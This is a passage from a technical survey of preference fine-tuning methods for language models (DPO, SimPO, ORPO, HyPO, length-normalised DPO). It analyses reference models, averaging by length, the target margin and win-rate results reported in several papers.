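| β | Mistral, by ratio | Mistral, by probability | Tulu 2, by ratio | Tulu 2, by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
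| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

As β falls, accuracy measured by probability rises steadily, but accuracy measured by the ratio barely changes. Meng and colleagues found a similar mismatch with average log-probabilities. In almost half of the training pairs that their DPO model ranked correctly by ratio, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

The DPO derivation never promised that better responses would be more probable. The best model multiplies the reference's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, so a good response that was very unlikely at the start can remain less likely than a worse one. In the three-answer example, C has the highest reward and the highest ratio score, but B is more probable. For any pair, if p is the share of judges who prefer the chosen response, Chen and colleagues show that the optimum satisfies

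log [π*(chosen) / π*(rejected)] = log [π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected)] + (1/β) log [p / (1 − p)]

In the pair with log-probabilities of −180 (chosen) and −100 (rejected), the first term on the right is −80. If three-quarters of judges prefer the chosen response, the second term is about 11 at β = 0.1, so the optimal gap is −69 and the rejected response remains far more probable. At β = 0.01 the second term is about 110, so the gap is +30 and the chosen response becomes more probable. This explains why a smaller β improves the ranking by probability.

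The optimum explains only part of the mismatch, because ordinary training also stops well short of it. Chen and colleagues calculated how often four existing models would rank pairs correctly by total probability if they were perfectly optimised. The median across values of β was between 93% and 99%, while the models' actual figures were 40% to 42%. The ideal figures are so high partly because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as a nearly certain preference.

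If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is higher than for the preferred one by c, the trained model ranks the pair correctly by probability only once the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). For c = 80 and β = 0.1, this is 0.0003. By then the pair's gradient weight is also about 0.0003, so the pair has almost no further effect on training. Chen and colleagues trained three models on Anthropic's dialogue data to see how often rankings flipped. In a run with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs were ranked correctly when validation loss was lowest.

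It is less clear how much this affects the quality of a model's answers. Meng and colleagues argue that the score should match the average log-probability because they see it as an approximation of what guides generation. Beam search builds several candidate responses and does use this average to choose among them. But the AlpacaEval 2 answers in these experiments were sampled one token at a time, without comparing finished responses. Chen and colleagues add that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities, so ranking accuracy based on them may have little practical meaning.

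Ranking more pairs correctly by probability also doesn't reliably improve a model's answers. At β = 0.005, Tulu 2 ranked 68% of pairs correctly but produced degenerate text. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but win rate later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes HyPO, which is meant to fix the mismatch while keeping the reference. HyPO changes the loss only for pairs that the reference ranks wrongly, replacing the reference's log-probability gap with zero whenever it is negative. In the paper's example, β is 1, the reference's gap is −3 and the trained model's is −1. The trained model still ranks this pair wrongly, but DPO gives it a weight of only 0.12, while HyPO gives it 0.73. The paper reports an average relative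 improvement over DPO of 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

HyPO may bring back a length problem that the reference had solved. The reference's gap is often negative just because the chosen response is longer, and on those pairs HyPO's loss uses the total score without the reference. At β = 0.1, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer would again start with nearly full weight.

### Stronger, mixed and updated references

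The derivation allows any reference model, not just a copy of the starting one. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose own win rates were 20.55% and 34.40%. The table shows the trained models' win rates at the best β for each combination.

| Trained model | Before DPO | Copy of itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
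|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.57% | 16.25% | 20.25% | 15.37% |
| Tulu 2 | 8.50% | 10.46% | 7.85% | 11.17% |

Each model improved only with the reference from its own family. The Mistral models share a base model, and Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2. Llama 2 and Llama 3 split text into tokens differently, but this didn't prevent Tulu 2's gain, since DPO needs only the reference's log-probability for each whole response. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference has to be compatible with the model being trained. Four combinations are little evidence for this, and Tulu 2 gained only 0.7 points over using a copy of itself as the reference.

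The best β with a compatible reference was 1.0, 50 to 100 times the best value with a copy. Such a strong penalty pulls the model towards the reference's relative probabilities, so some of the improvement may have come from imitating a better model. Mistral's 20.25% is very close to the reference's own win rate.

A similar model that has already been preference-trained may be a better reference than a much larger model. In a preliminary test, *sDPO* (2024) reports better results with a 7-billion-parameter reference that had been through DPO than with a more capable 70-billion-parameter one. The sDPO method splits the training data into steps and uses more aligned models as references as training proceeds.

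Pan and colleagues train a model with DPO or SimPO, then use the result as the reference when training the original model with DPO on the same pairs. Because this reference differs from the starting model, the pairs no longer begin with equal weights. Pairs that the model learned well in the first run start with more weight, and pairs it failed to learn start with less.

This raised length-controlled win rates by 2.5 points on average, with little change in response length. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, because two epochs of ordinary DPO on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model reached only 35.2%, compared with 39.3% for the new method. References worked better on pairs from their own training data than on other pairs from the same dataset.

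Mixing several references has been less successful. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using length-normalised DPO, with each of seven references alone and with weighted mixtures of them. On a safety dataset, six of the seven single references beat every mixture. On UltraFeedback, only one mixture came out ahead, and some failed with numerical errors, possibly because the responses were long. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of a single reference matters little and that the reference serves mainly to keep the text coherent.

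That conflicts with Liu and colleagues' results. But Wu and Echarghaoui measured how accurately the model ranked held-out pairs by average log-probability. This accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the model's answers, so their experiment doesn't settle whether a better reference leads to better answers.

Other methods update the reference during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduced TR-DPO, which either replaces the reference with a copy of the trained model after a set number of steps or gradually blends the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the blend as

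π_ref ← α π + (1 − α) π_ref

where α is between 0 and 1 and the formula applies to the models' parameters. The guide gives the usual reason for updating, which is that a fixed reference becomes stale and limits further improvement. Copying the trained model resets every ratio margin to 0 and every weight to 0.5, so pairs on which training had almost stopped count fully again. It also weakens the protection against drift, because the penalty now applies only to changes since the last copy.

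Resetting the reference between separate training stages is common. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) studies DPO in successive stages and uses the model from the start of each stage as that stage's reference, to match practical pipelines. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which combines repeated rounds of DPO with model merging, warns that updates may continue in a biased direction once the reference is no longer a reliable anchor.

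### What the reference costs

An ordinary implementation of DPO keeps the reference model in memory and runs it on both responses in every pair. Meng and colleagues compared this with SimPO, which doesn't use a reference model, by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs. SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less peak memory per GPU. They note that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if it computed the reference model's log-probabilities separately from training, though this wasn't standard practice in 2024.

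A frozen reference model's log-probabilities don't change, so developers can compute them once before training. The DPO margin formula uses only one number per pair from the reference, the difference between its log-probabilities for the two responses. For the 61,100 training pairs in UltraFeedback, these numbers take up about a quarter of a megabyte.

If the reference log-probabilities are computed before training and stored, the reference model doesn't have to be in memory during training, but it still has to process the whole dataset once. This saves little computation for a single one-epoch run. Testing five values of β for three epochs each would otherwise take 15 passes over the dataset with the reference model, and precomputing removes 14. The saving disappears if the reference changes during training or the model keeps generating new responses, because the stored values no longer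 apply.

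## The average log-probability per token

The averaged score, (β / n) log π(y | x), is computed using only the model being trained, as the total score is. Unlike the total score, it doesn't give a pair a large starting margin just because one response is longer. Two responses whose tokens average a log-probability of −1 start with the same score, even if one has 100 tokens and the other 200.

### From beam search to ORPO

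Averaging log-probabilities over tokens is older than preference fine-tuning. Beam search uses the average to compare candidate responses of different lengths, and Meng and colleagues note that it is also commonly used to choose among the options in multiple-choice tests of language models.

RRHF, a method from 2023, used the average for preference training. For one pair, its loss is

max(0, (1/n_r) log π(rejected) − (1/n_c) log π(chosen)) − λ log π(chosen)

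where n_c and n_r are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The first part is a hinge loss with a threshold of zero, so it vanishes as soon as the chosen response has the higher average, however small its lead. The second part is a supervised term with weight λ, like the one in CPO.

ORPO, from 2024, turns the average back into a number between 0 and 1, p(y) = exp((1/n) log π(y)), which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Its score is the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), and its loss is

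−log p(chosen) − λ log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected))

In the earlier example, the chosen response had an average log-probability of −0.9 and the rejected one −1.0. Their values of p are 0.41 and 0.37, and their log-odds are −0.38 and −0.54, so the gap of 0.10 between the averages becomes a gap of 0.16 between the log-odds. This magnification increases with p. At p = 0.9, a small increase in the average raises the log-odds by about ten times that amount.

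### The SimPO loss

SimPO uses the average directly, without odds or a supervised term. It puts the averaged score into the logistic pair loss and subtracts the target margin γ:

loss = −log σ((β/n_c) log π(chosen) − (β/n_r) log π(rejected) − γ)

If the two responses in a pair have equal average log-probabilities, the pair's gradient weight starts at σ(γ), whatever their lengths. This is 0.73 when γ is 1. Under the total score at β = 0.1, a length difference of 100 tokens pushed the weight almost to 1 or 0.

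Meng and colleagues tested whether dividing by length changes what a model learns. They grouped UltraFeedback training pairs by the difference in length between the two responses and measured the gap between the responses' average scores after training. With SimPO, the chosen response scored higher at every length difference. When they trained without dividing by length, the chosen response scored lower than the rejected one when it was the shorter of the two. The model had learned little from those pairs, as expected from the gradient weights.

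### Why the average is not a probability

The average log-probability is the logarithm of p, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *SimPER* that p is the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Their loss is p(rejected) − p(chosen), with no β or γ.

The geometric means of all possible responses don't add up to 1. Suppose a model always writes ten tokens and picks A or B with equal probability for each. Its 1,024 possible responses each have a probability of 1/1,024, so their probabilities add up to 1. The geometric mean for each response is 1/2, so the geometric means add up to 512. Allowing longer responses makes this sum grow without limit. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024), an essay that argues for length normalisation from first principles, also treats infinite strings as a subtle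 problem in training language models.

DPO's derivation needs probabilities that add up to 1, so it doesn't carry over to p. It is still possible to work out which model the averaged score favors. Suppose γ is 0 and judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward r. The expected loss on a pair is lowest when the margin equals the reward gap. If this holds for every pair, then

(β/n) log π(y | x) = r(x, y) + c(x)

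where c(x) depends only on the prompt. Solving for the probability gives

π(y | x) = [exp((r(x, y) + c(x)) / β)]ⁿ

The expression in square brackets is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It depends on the reward but not on the length. If responses have a maximum length, one value of c(x) makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1.

At the optimum for the averaged score, two equally good answers have the same average log-probability, so the longer one has a lower total. An ordinary language model already behaves roughly like this, so reaching this optimum changes the starting model less than reaching the optimum for the total score, where both answers have the same total.

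The value of β still matters. With β = 2, a reward gap of 1 means that the geometric means of the token probabilities differ by a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65. If both answers have 100 tokens, the one with the higher reward is e⁵⁰ times as likely as the other. Under DPO with β = 0.1, the same reward gap changes the relative probability of the two answers by a factor of only e¹⁰.

### Does generation favor a high average?

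Meng and colleagues argue that training should use the average log-probability as its score because of how models generate text. They claim that generation favors responses with a high average, and that a training score that ranks responses differently from this average makes the model's answers worse.

The premise about generation is true of beam search, but not of the token-by-token sampling that Meng and colleagues used for AlpacaEval 2, with temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and then rescales them, so a token twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. This favors likely tokens at each step, but not necessarily responses with a high average log-probability.

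Even choosing the most likely token at every step, as they did on Arena-Hard, doesn't guarantee a high average log-probability. Suppose a two-token answer can start with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). The most likely next token has a probability of 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Choosing the most likely token each time produces the answer that starts with A, whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.42. The geometric mean for the answer that starts with B is 0.60.

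At a temperature of 1, the chance of sampling a particular response is its total probability. A particular long response is therefore far less likely than a particular short one with the same average log-probability per token, although there are many more possible long responses. This makes the average only a loose guide to what the model will write.

### Does a mismatch make answers worse?

Meng and colleagues offer the other premise as a hypothesis. SimPO's score is the average log-probability, so it can't have DPO's mismatch between ranking by score and ranking by that average. It also ranks more held-out pairs correctly than DPO and has higher win rates. But unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model, divides by length and uses a target margin, so the comparison can't show that removing the mismatch caused the improvement.

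RRHF also trains on the average, so it has no such mismatch, yet in Meng and colleagues' tests it had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO on all four models. On their supervised Mistral model, RRHF reached 11.6%, DPO 15.1% and SimPO 21.5%. Using the average as the score is therefore not enough to beat DPO, although RRHF's supervised term may partly explain its lower win rate. Adding a supervised term to SimPO lowered the win rate of a Llama 3 model from 53.7% to 41.4%, but raised its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 55.7 to 64.1.

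Within SimPO, better ranking also doesn't always lead to better answers. When Meng and colleagues raised γ, the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly kept rising, but the win rate rose and then fell. Chen and colleagues had seen the same pattern over the course of training.

The better argument for averaging is that it stops length differences from determining which pairs the model learns from. This holds regardless of how the model generates text.

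### What the target margin does

DPO's reference model gives each pair its own target. Çağatan and Akgün describe γ as a fixed substitute for these targets and relate it to the finite target in IPO.

Training keeps pushing the scores apart after the gap between them reaches γ, because the logistic loss has no sharp threshold. When the gap equals γ, the loss is 0.693 and the gradient weight is 0.5, the same as for a DPO pair at the start of training, and the average log-probabilities differ by γ/β. The table gives examples for the settings that Meng and colleagues chose after tuning. They did the supervised fine-tuning of the "Base" models themselves, while the "Instruct" models are released chat models. The last column gives e^(γ/β), the factor by which the chosen response's typical token probability exceeds the rejected one's when the gap equals γ.

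| Model | β | γ | γ/β | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, pairs ranked by a stronger reward model | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.35 |

The target varies a lot, and γ alone predicts it poorly. The last row has the largest γ but the second-smallest target. Both Mistral values of γ fall outside the range of 0.5 to 1.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend.

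A constant target does not account for how much the two responses differ. Suppose two 200-token answers differ in a single word. With γ/β = 0.5, SimPO sets a target gap of 100 between their total log-probabilities, the same as for two completely different 200-token answers. A reference model would usually give the two near-identical answers similar probabilities, so DPO would start with a target close to zero.

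Meng and colleagues later tested adding a constant to DPO as well and found no benefit. The length-controlled win rate barely changed for Mistral-Base (from 15.1% to 15.2%) and fell from 26.8% to 23.0% for Mistral-Instruct. They suggest that the reference model already supplies a margin for each pair.

### Probabilities that no longer add up to one

With γ in the formula, the modelled probability that a judge prefers A to B is σ(s_A − s_B − γ), where s is the averaged score. Swapping the two responses gives σ(s_B − s_A − γ). These probabilities would add up to 1 without γ, but a positive γ lowers both, so their sum is less than 1. If the scores are equal and γ is 1, each is 0.27 and the sum is 0.54. The formula doesn't assign the remaining 0.46 to ties or any other outcome.

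Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call such a constant a home advantage. A model of football matches gives the home team a bonus. The probabilities of a home win and an away win still add up to 1, because everyone knows before the match who is at home. In SimPO, the handicap always goes to the response that has already won the comparison. The formula therefore works more like the margin in a classifier, which requires the right answer to win by a clear distance, and doesn't describe how judges choose.

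Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, offer a different interpretation. They present SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference U, which gives every token in a vocabulary of V tokens the same probability, 1/V. They set

γ = β [log U(chosen) − log U(rejected)]

and treat this as a constant. But a response of n tokens has log U = −n log V, so the right-hand side equals β (n_r − n_c) log V. It changes from pair to pair and is zero when the lengths match. After division by length, both terms become −log V and cancel, which leaves γ = 0. Their proof avoids this by assuming that the chosen and rejected responses come from distinct subsets of the vocabulary, but in practice a good and a bad answer share most of their words. A uniform reference can explain why SimPO has no reference term, but it doesn't explain a positive γ.

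### When γ is too large

Raising γ flattens the distribution of margins and lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Meng and colleagues found that this helps at first but can eventually make the model degenerate. They suspect a trade-off between matching the true rewards and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated.

A log-probability can't rise above zero. In the example pair, the chosen response's average starts at −0.9 and the rejected response's at −1.0. With β = 2 and γ = 5, the target gap is 2.5. Even if the model came to predict every token of the chosen response with certainty, that response's average would rise by only 0.9, so the rejected response's average would have to fall to −2.5. Real text is never that predictable, so most of the gap has to come from making rejected responses less likely. This can make chosen responses less likely too, since the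 two often share wording.

A large γ also gives pairs that the model already ranks correctly almost as much weight in the gradient as pairs it gets wrong. At a margin of 0.2, the gradient weight is 0.69 for γ = 1 and 0.99 for γ = 5.

The best γ differs between models. Xiao and colleagues show this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers a judge model grades from 1 to 10, and use this finding to argue for a loss without γ. But MT-Bench is weak evidence for small differences, because most methods get nearly the same grade on it.

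### A separate target for each pair

Some later methods keep the averaged score but let the target vary. AlphaDPO adds to γ a term that grows with the pair's ratio margin, so pairs that training has already separated get a higher target. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 30.2% to 32.3%. Using the reference's own margin for the extra term, which is closer to what DPO does, raised a Llama 3 model from 55.6% to 56.3% but lowered Mistral from 30.2% to 28.6%.

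Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, do nearly the opposite with RMiPO. They use log [π(y | x) / π(y)] to measure how much the prompt raises the probability of each response. The further the chosen response leads on this measure, the lower its target, which falls from 1.6 towards 0.3. In their table, RMiPO scores 38.1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, against 32.1% for SimPO.

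One method raises the target for well-separated pairs and the other lowers it, yet both reportedly outperform SimPO. A test by Liao and colleagues suggests that varying the target contributes little to the gain from their method, RMiPO. When they restricted the target to between 1.0 and 1.2, RMiPO was almost identical to SimPO with γ = 1.1, but it still reached 36.9% and kept 4.8 points of its 6.0-point lead. Their figures for SimPO and the older methods match Meng and colleagues' 2024 results to the decimal, so the SimPO baseline probably comes from that paper rather than a new run. Much of RMiPO's lead may therefore come from differences in training or evaluation.

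### Removing the division or the margin

Meng and colleagues tested the two parts of SimPO by removing one at a time. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, with the length-controlled rate before the slash and the raw rate after it. The lengths are averages on the same benchmark, probably in characters.

| Training | Mistral-Base, win rate | Mistral-Base, length | Mistral-Instruct, win rate | Mistral-Instruct, length |
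|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.4% / 6.2% | 914 | 17.1% / 14.7% | 1,676 |
| DPO | 15.1% / 12.5% | 1,477 | 26.8% / 24.9% | 1,808 |
| SimPO | 21.5% / 20.8% | 1,868 | 32.1% / 34.8% | 2,193 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% / 14.3% | – | 30.9% / 34.2% | – |
| SimPO without division by length | 11.9% / 13.2% | 2,345 | 19.1% / 19.7% | 2,067 |

Setting the margin γ to 0 lowered Mistral-Base's score by 4.7 points but Mistral-Instruct's by only 1.2. The tuned γ for Mistral-Instruct was just 0.3, so setting it to 0 was a small change. Both models still beat DPO without the margin.

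Removing the division did more damage and left both models below DPO. Mistral-Base's answers grew by a quarter, and Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages in them. Its win rate was 11.9%. Liu and colleagues also found that the total score does badly in this setting. They used almost the same supervised model, tuned β separately, and measured a win rate of 12.8%.

The Mistral-Instruct result is harder to interpret. Answers on AlpacaEval 2 became slightly shorter without the division, so extra length can't explain the 13-point fall. On Arena-Hard, the same change made answers 26% longer (679 against 539) and lowered the win rate from 21.0% to 16.3%.

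The training pairs may explain why length grew less consistently. Mistral-Base was trained on the original answers in UltraFeedback, a dataset that Meng and colleagues describe as having a strong length bias. Mistral-Instruct was trained on pairs of its own answers, in which the chosen and rejected responses were similar in length. Similar lengths should make the total score favor long answers less, but by the same logic, removing the division by length should also have done less harm.

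### The conflicting result for Mistral-Instruct

Liao and colleagues' 2026 paper reports much higher win rates for SimPO without division by length on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The length-controlled win rate is 30.5% instead of 19.1%, and the raw win rate is 38.2% instead of 19.7%.

This is probably not a new measurement, because *AlphaDPO* had already reported the same two numbers. Its results for DPO and AlphaDPO also match those in the 2026 table, for both Mistral and Llama 3. Independent runs with sampled answers would be unlikely to agree to the decimal so many times. The 2026 paper also gives ordinary DPO 26.8% on Mistral-7B-Instruct in its main table and 20.3% in the table without normalisation, although DPO never divides by length. The two tables seem to combine results from different experiments, so comparing SimPO's 32.1% in one with its 30.5% in the other doesn't measure the effect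 of dividing by length.

Wu and colleagues ran SimPO both ways themselves, which allows a better comparison:

| Model | Length-controlled, with division | Length-controlled, without | Raw, with division | Raw, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30.2% | 30.5% | 32.1% | 38.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.8% | 42.4% | 38.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, stronger reward model | 55.6% | 49.2% | 49.6% | 52.6% |
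| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 72.4% | 71.2% | 65.0% | 69.9% |

DPO appears in both tables these figures come from. DPO doesn't divide by length, so its entries should be the same, but they differ by up to 0.8 points in the length-controlled win rate and 2.5 points in the raw win rate. Differences of about that size may be noise. By this standard, dividing by length clearly improved the length-controlled win rate in only one of the four settings. The raw win rate was higher without the division in all four. Wu and colleagues don't report lengths for these runs, but we would expect this pattern if the models trained without the division gave longer answers.

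The two groups' setups were otherwise similar. Wu and colleagues used Meng and colleagues' training pairs and decoding settings, with the same batch size and a single epoch. They repeated the SimPO runs because the Mistral and Llama models had been updated since the earlier paper. Their starting Mistral model had a length-controlled win rate of 19.0%, compared with 17.1% in that paper. This 1.9-point difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 11.4 points, especially as their normalised SimPO run did slightly worse than the original. Sampling noise is also too small to explain the gap, since Meng and colleagues report standard deviations below 1.5 points for these win rates.

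Tuning is a more likely cause. Removing the division multiplies a response's score by its length, so a β that suits the average acts as if it were hundreds of times larger. The margin also becomes negligible. If β stayed at 2.5 and γ at 0.3, the target gap between the two total log-probabilities would be only 0.12, which is less than a thousandth per token in a 200-token answer. Neither paper states the β for its runs without the division. Wu and colleagues searched learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ and found the methods highly sensitive to them, but it isn't clear whether either group tuned the runs without the division separately.

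The results also support this. Meng and colleagues' model trained without dividing by length was only 2 points better than its starting model, and its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were no longer than SimPO's. It seems to have learned little, or to have degenerated. Wu and colleagues' model improved by 11.5 points, and its much higher raw win rate suggests that its answers were long but often good. DPO's win rate on Mistral-7B-Instruct also differed between the two papers, at 26.8% and 20.3%, so differences in setup can change a win rate by several points even for a standard method.

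The large drop on Mistral-Instruct is therefore weak evidence that the averaged score is essential. The evidence is stronger for Mistral-Base, where the chosen answers tend to be longer and another group found a similar result. When a model learns from its own answers, dividing by length may do more to keep answers short than to improve their quality. The 6.4-point difference on one Llama 3 model suggests it can sometimes do both.

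## The averaged log-ratio

The averaged ratio score, (β / n) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], keeps DPO's reference model and adds SimPO's division by length. In the logistic pair loss, it gives length-normalised DPO:

loss = −log σ((β/n_c) log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − (β/n_r) log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Two groups tested this loss within weeks of each other in mid-2024. In *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) started from an inconsistency between training stages. Supervised fine-tuning normally averages its loss over tokens, while DPO sums the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response. Meng and colleagues tested it because other researchers had asked whether SimPO's components would also improve DPO.

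### What the reference and the averaging each do

The reference model cancels differences in how predictable two texts were before training. Suppose the chosen response is an original poem whose tokens have an average log-probability of −1.5, and the rejected one is a string of stock phrases averaging −0.5. With β = 2, SimPO's margin on this pair starts at −2 before γ is subtracted. With a reference model, both scores start at 0, so the pair has the usual gradient weight of 0.5.

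Averaging the log-ratio over tokens counters the length effect that returns once training has changed the model. If every token's log-ratio changes by the same amount, the sum changes more for a longer response, but the average changes by that amount at any length.

Regrouping the logarithms shows how the loss relates to SimPO. Writing "avg" for the average log-probability per token,

averaged ratio margin = β [avg π(chosen) − avg π(rejected)] − β [avg π_ref(chosen) − avg π_ref(rejected)]

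The first part is SimPO's margin without γ. The second part replaces γ with a target that differs from pair to pair. In the earlier example, the reference's averages were −0.9 and −1.0, so the target is 0.5 at β = 5. If the reference gives the rejected response the higher average, the target is negative.

### Converting β

After averaging, each token's log-ratio has a weight of β/n instead of β:

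| Tokens in the response | Weight of each token's log-ratio at β = 5 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 250 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 |

Averaging the log-ratio divides each token's weight by the response length, so a β of 5 weights each token of a 250-token response by 0.02. Although 5 is much larger than DPO's traditional β of 0.1, this per-token weight is within the range of 0.01 to 0.1 that Meng and colleagues searched for ordinary DPO. Multiplying an ordinary β by the typical response length gives a rough equivalent for the averaged log-ratio. UltraFeedback's answers average 305 tokens, so the values of 0.01 and 0.02 that worked best for Liu and colleagues' two models correspond to about 3 and 6.

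Averaging the log-ratio over tokens without changing β makes the loss almost insensitive to the model. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2 would require the two average log-ratios to differ by 20. The ratio of a typical token's probability under the model to its probability under the reference would have to be almost 500 million times as high in the chosen response as in the rejected one. An experiment that introduced averaging but kept β fixed would therefore mostly measure the effect of a much smaller β.

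Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to summarise Reddit posts and tuned β separately for summed and averaged log-ratios, trying five values for each loss. With averaging, the best β rose from 0.1 to 3 for DPO and from 0.01 to 0.3 for IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Both increases are 30-fold, although the paper's main text gives a factor of ten. A 30-fold increase is about what the conversion predicts, since Reddit summaries are a few dozen tokens long. The values they tried were roughly a factor of three apart, so the experiment couldn't test the prediction more precisely.

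No single conversion between the two kinds of β works for every response in a dataset of mixed lengths. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise warn that choosing comparable values for the two βs doesn't make the KL regularisation equal.

### The best model under the averaged loss

Suppose again that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward r, and that the expected loss on every pair is as low as possible. The margin then equals the reward gap, so

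(β/n) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = r(x, y) − c(x)

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. Solving for the probability gives

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(n (r(x, y) − c(x)) / β)

Increasing c(x) lowers every probability, so if response length is capped, exactly one value of c(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In ordinary DPO, the equivalent constant divides every probability by the same amount, Z(x). Here c(x) is multiplied by n inside the exponential, so it has a stronger effect on longer responses.

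Grinsztajn and colleagues derive the same relation in three steps. They replace the reference's response probabilities with geometric means of its token probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, then apply the standard RLHF solution, and finally undo the averaging. In their notation, c(x) is β log Z(x). Their formula for the last step raises each probability to the power n and rescales the results by one constant. This isn't quite right when lengths differ, because the constant must also be raised to the power n. The error doesn't affect their loss, which they derive without using that formula.

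### What the loss optimises

The constant c(x) also shows which objective this model maximises. For any model π, consider

average of n (r − c) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the RLHF objective with n (r − c) in place of the reward. Its highest possible value is β times the logarithm of the sum of π_ref exp(n (r − c) / β) over all responses. By the definition of c, that sum is 1, so the highest value is 0, and the model above reaches it. Every other model has a value below 0. Rearranging gives, for every π,

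c(x) ≥ [average of n r − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)] / average of n

with equality only for the best model. The constant c(x) is therefore the highest attainable value of the right-hand side, and length-normalised DPO aims at the model that attains it.

This objective counts r once for every token in the response, subtracts the KL penalty from the expected total, and divides by the expected length. Adding a constant to every reward raises the objective by that constant and leaves the best model unchanged, as it should, since comparisons depend only on differences in reward. If all responses had the same length n, the objective would be the average of r minus (β/n) × KL, which is ordinary RLHF with the converted β.

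When answers differ in length, their lengths still affect the optimum. In the following example, the reference gives each of four answers a probability of 0.25. β is 1 for the ratio score and 100 for the averaged ratio score, so the two settings match for a 100-token answer.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Best probability, ratio score | Best probability, averaged ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
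| Good, short | 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Good, long | 200 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Poor, short | 100 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Poor, long | 200 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The ratio score preserves the relative probabilities that equally good answers had in the reference. Under the averaged ratio score, the long good answer becomes more probable than the short good one, and the long poor answer less probable than the short poor one. Answers with a reward above c, which is 0.69 here, gain probability, and answers below it lose probability. Both effects are stronger for longer answers.

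These effects largely cancel in the example, where the expected length rises only from 150 to 153 tokens. It would rise further if the long answers were usually the better ones. The effect on a single comparison can still be large at realistic settings. Suppose β = 5 and two answers of 100 and 200 tokens both have a reward 0.1 above c. At the optimum, the ratio of the longer answer's probability to the shorter one's is e², or about 7.4, times what it was under the reference.

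Dividing by length stops long responses from accumulating larger scores, but length still affects the probabilities the optimal model assigns to responses. As with ordinary DPO, training stops well short of the optimum, so this effect may be much weaker in practice.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue on related grounds in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* that averaging maximises the average reward per token instead of the total reward of the response. This is accurate if each token's log-ratio counts as that token's reward. But the judge's reward for the whole response, r, is not divided by the response's length. Dividing it would favor short answers. In the objective above, the average of n r divided by the average of n is an average of r that gives more weight to longer responses, so maximising it still favors answers that judges rate highly. The objection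 shows that averaging changes the objective, but not that the new objective leads to worse answers.

### Adding averaging to DPO

In July 2024, Meng and colleagues tested DPO with averaging on two of their models. Together with their runs without a reference model, this gives results for all four scores. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Score | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
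|---|---|---|
| Total | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| Averaged (SimPO with γ = 0) | 16.8% | 30.9% |
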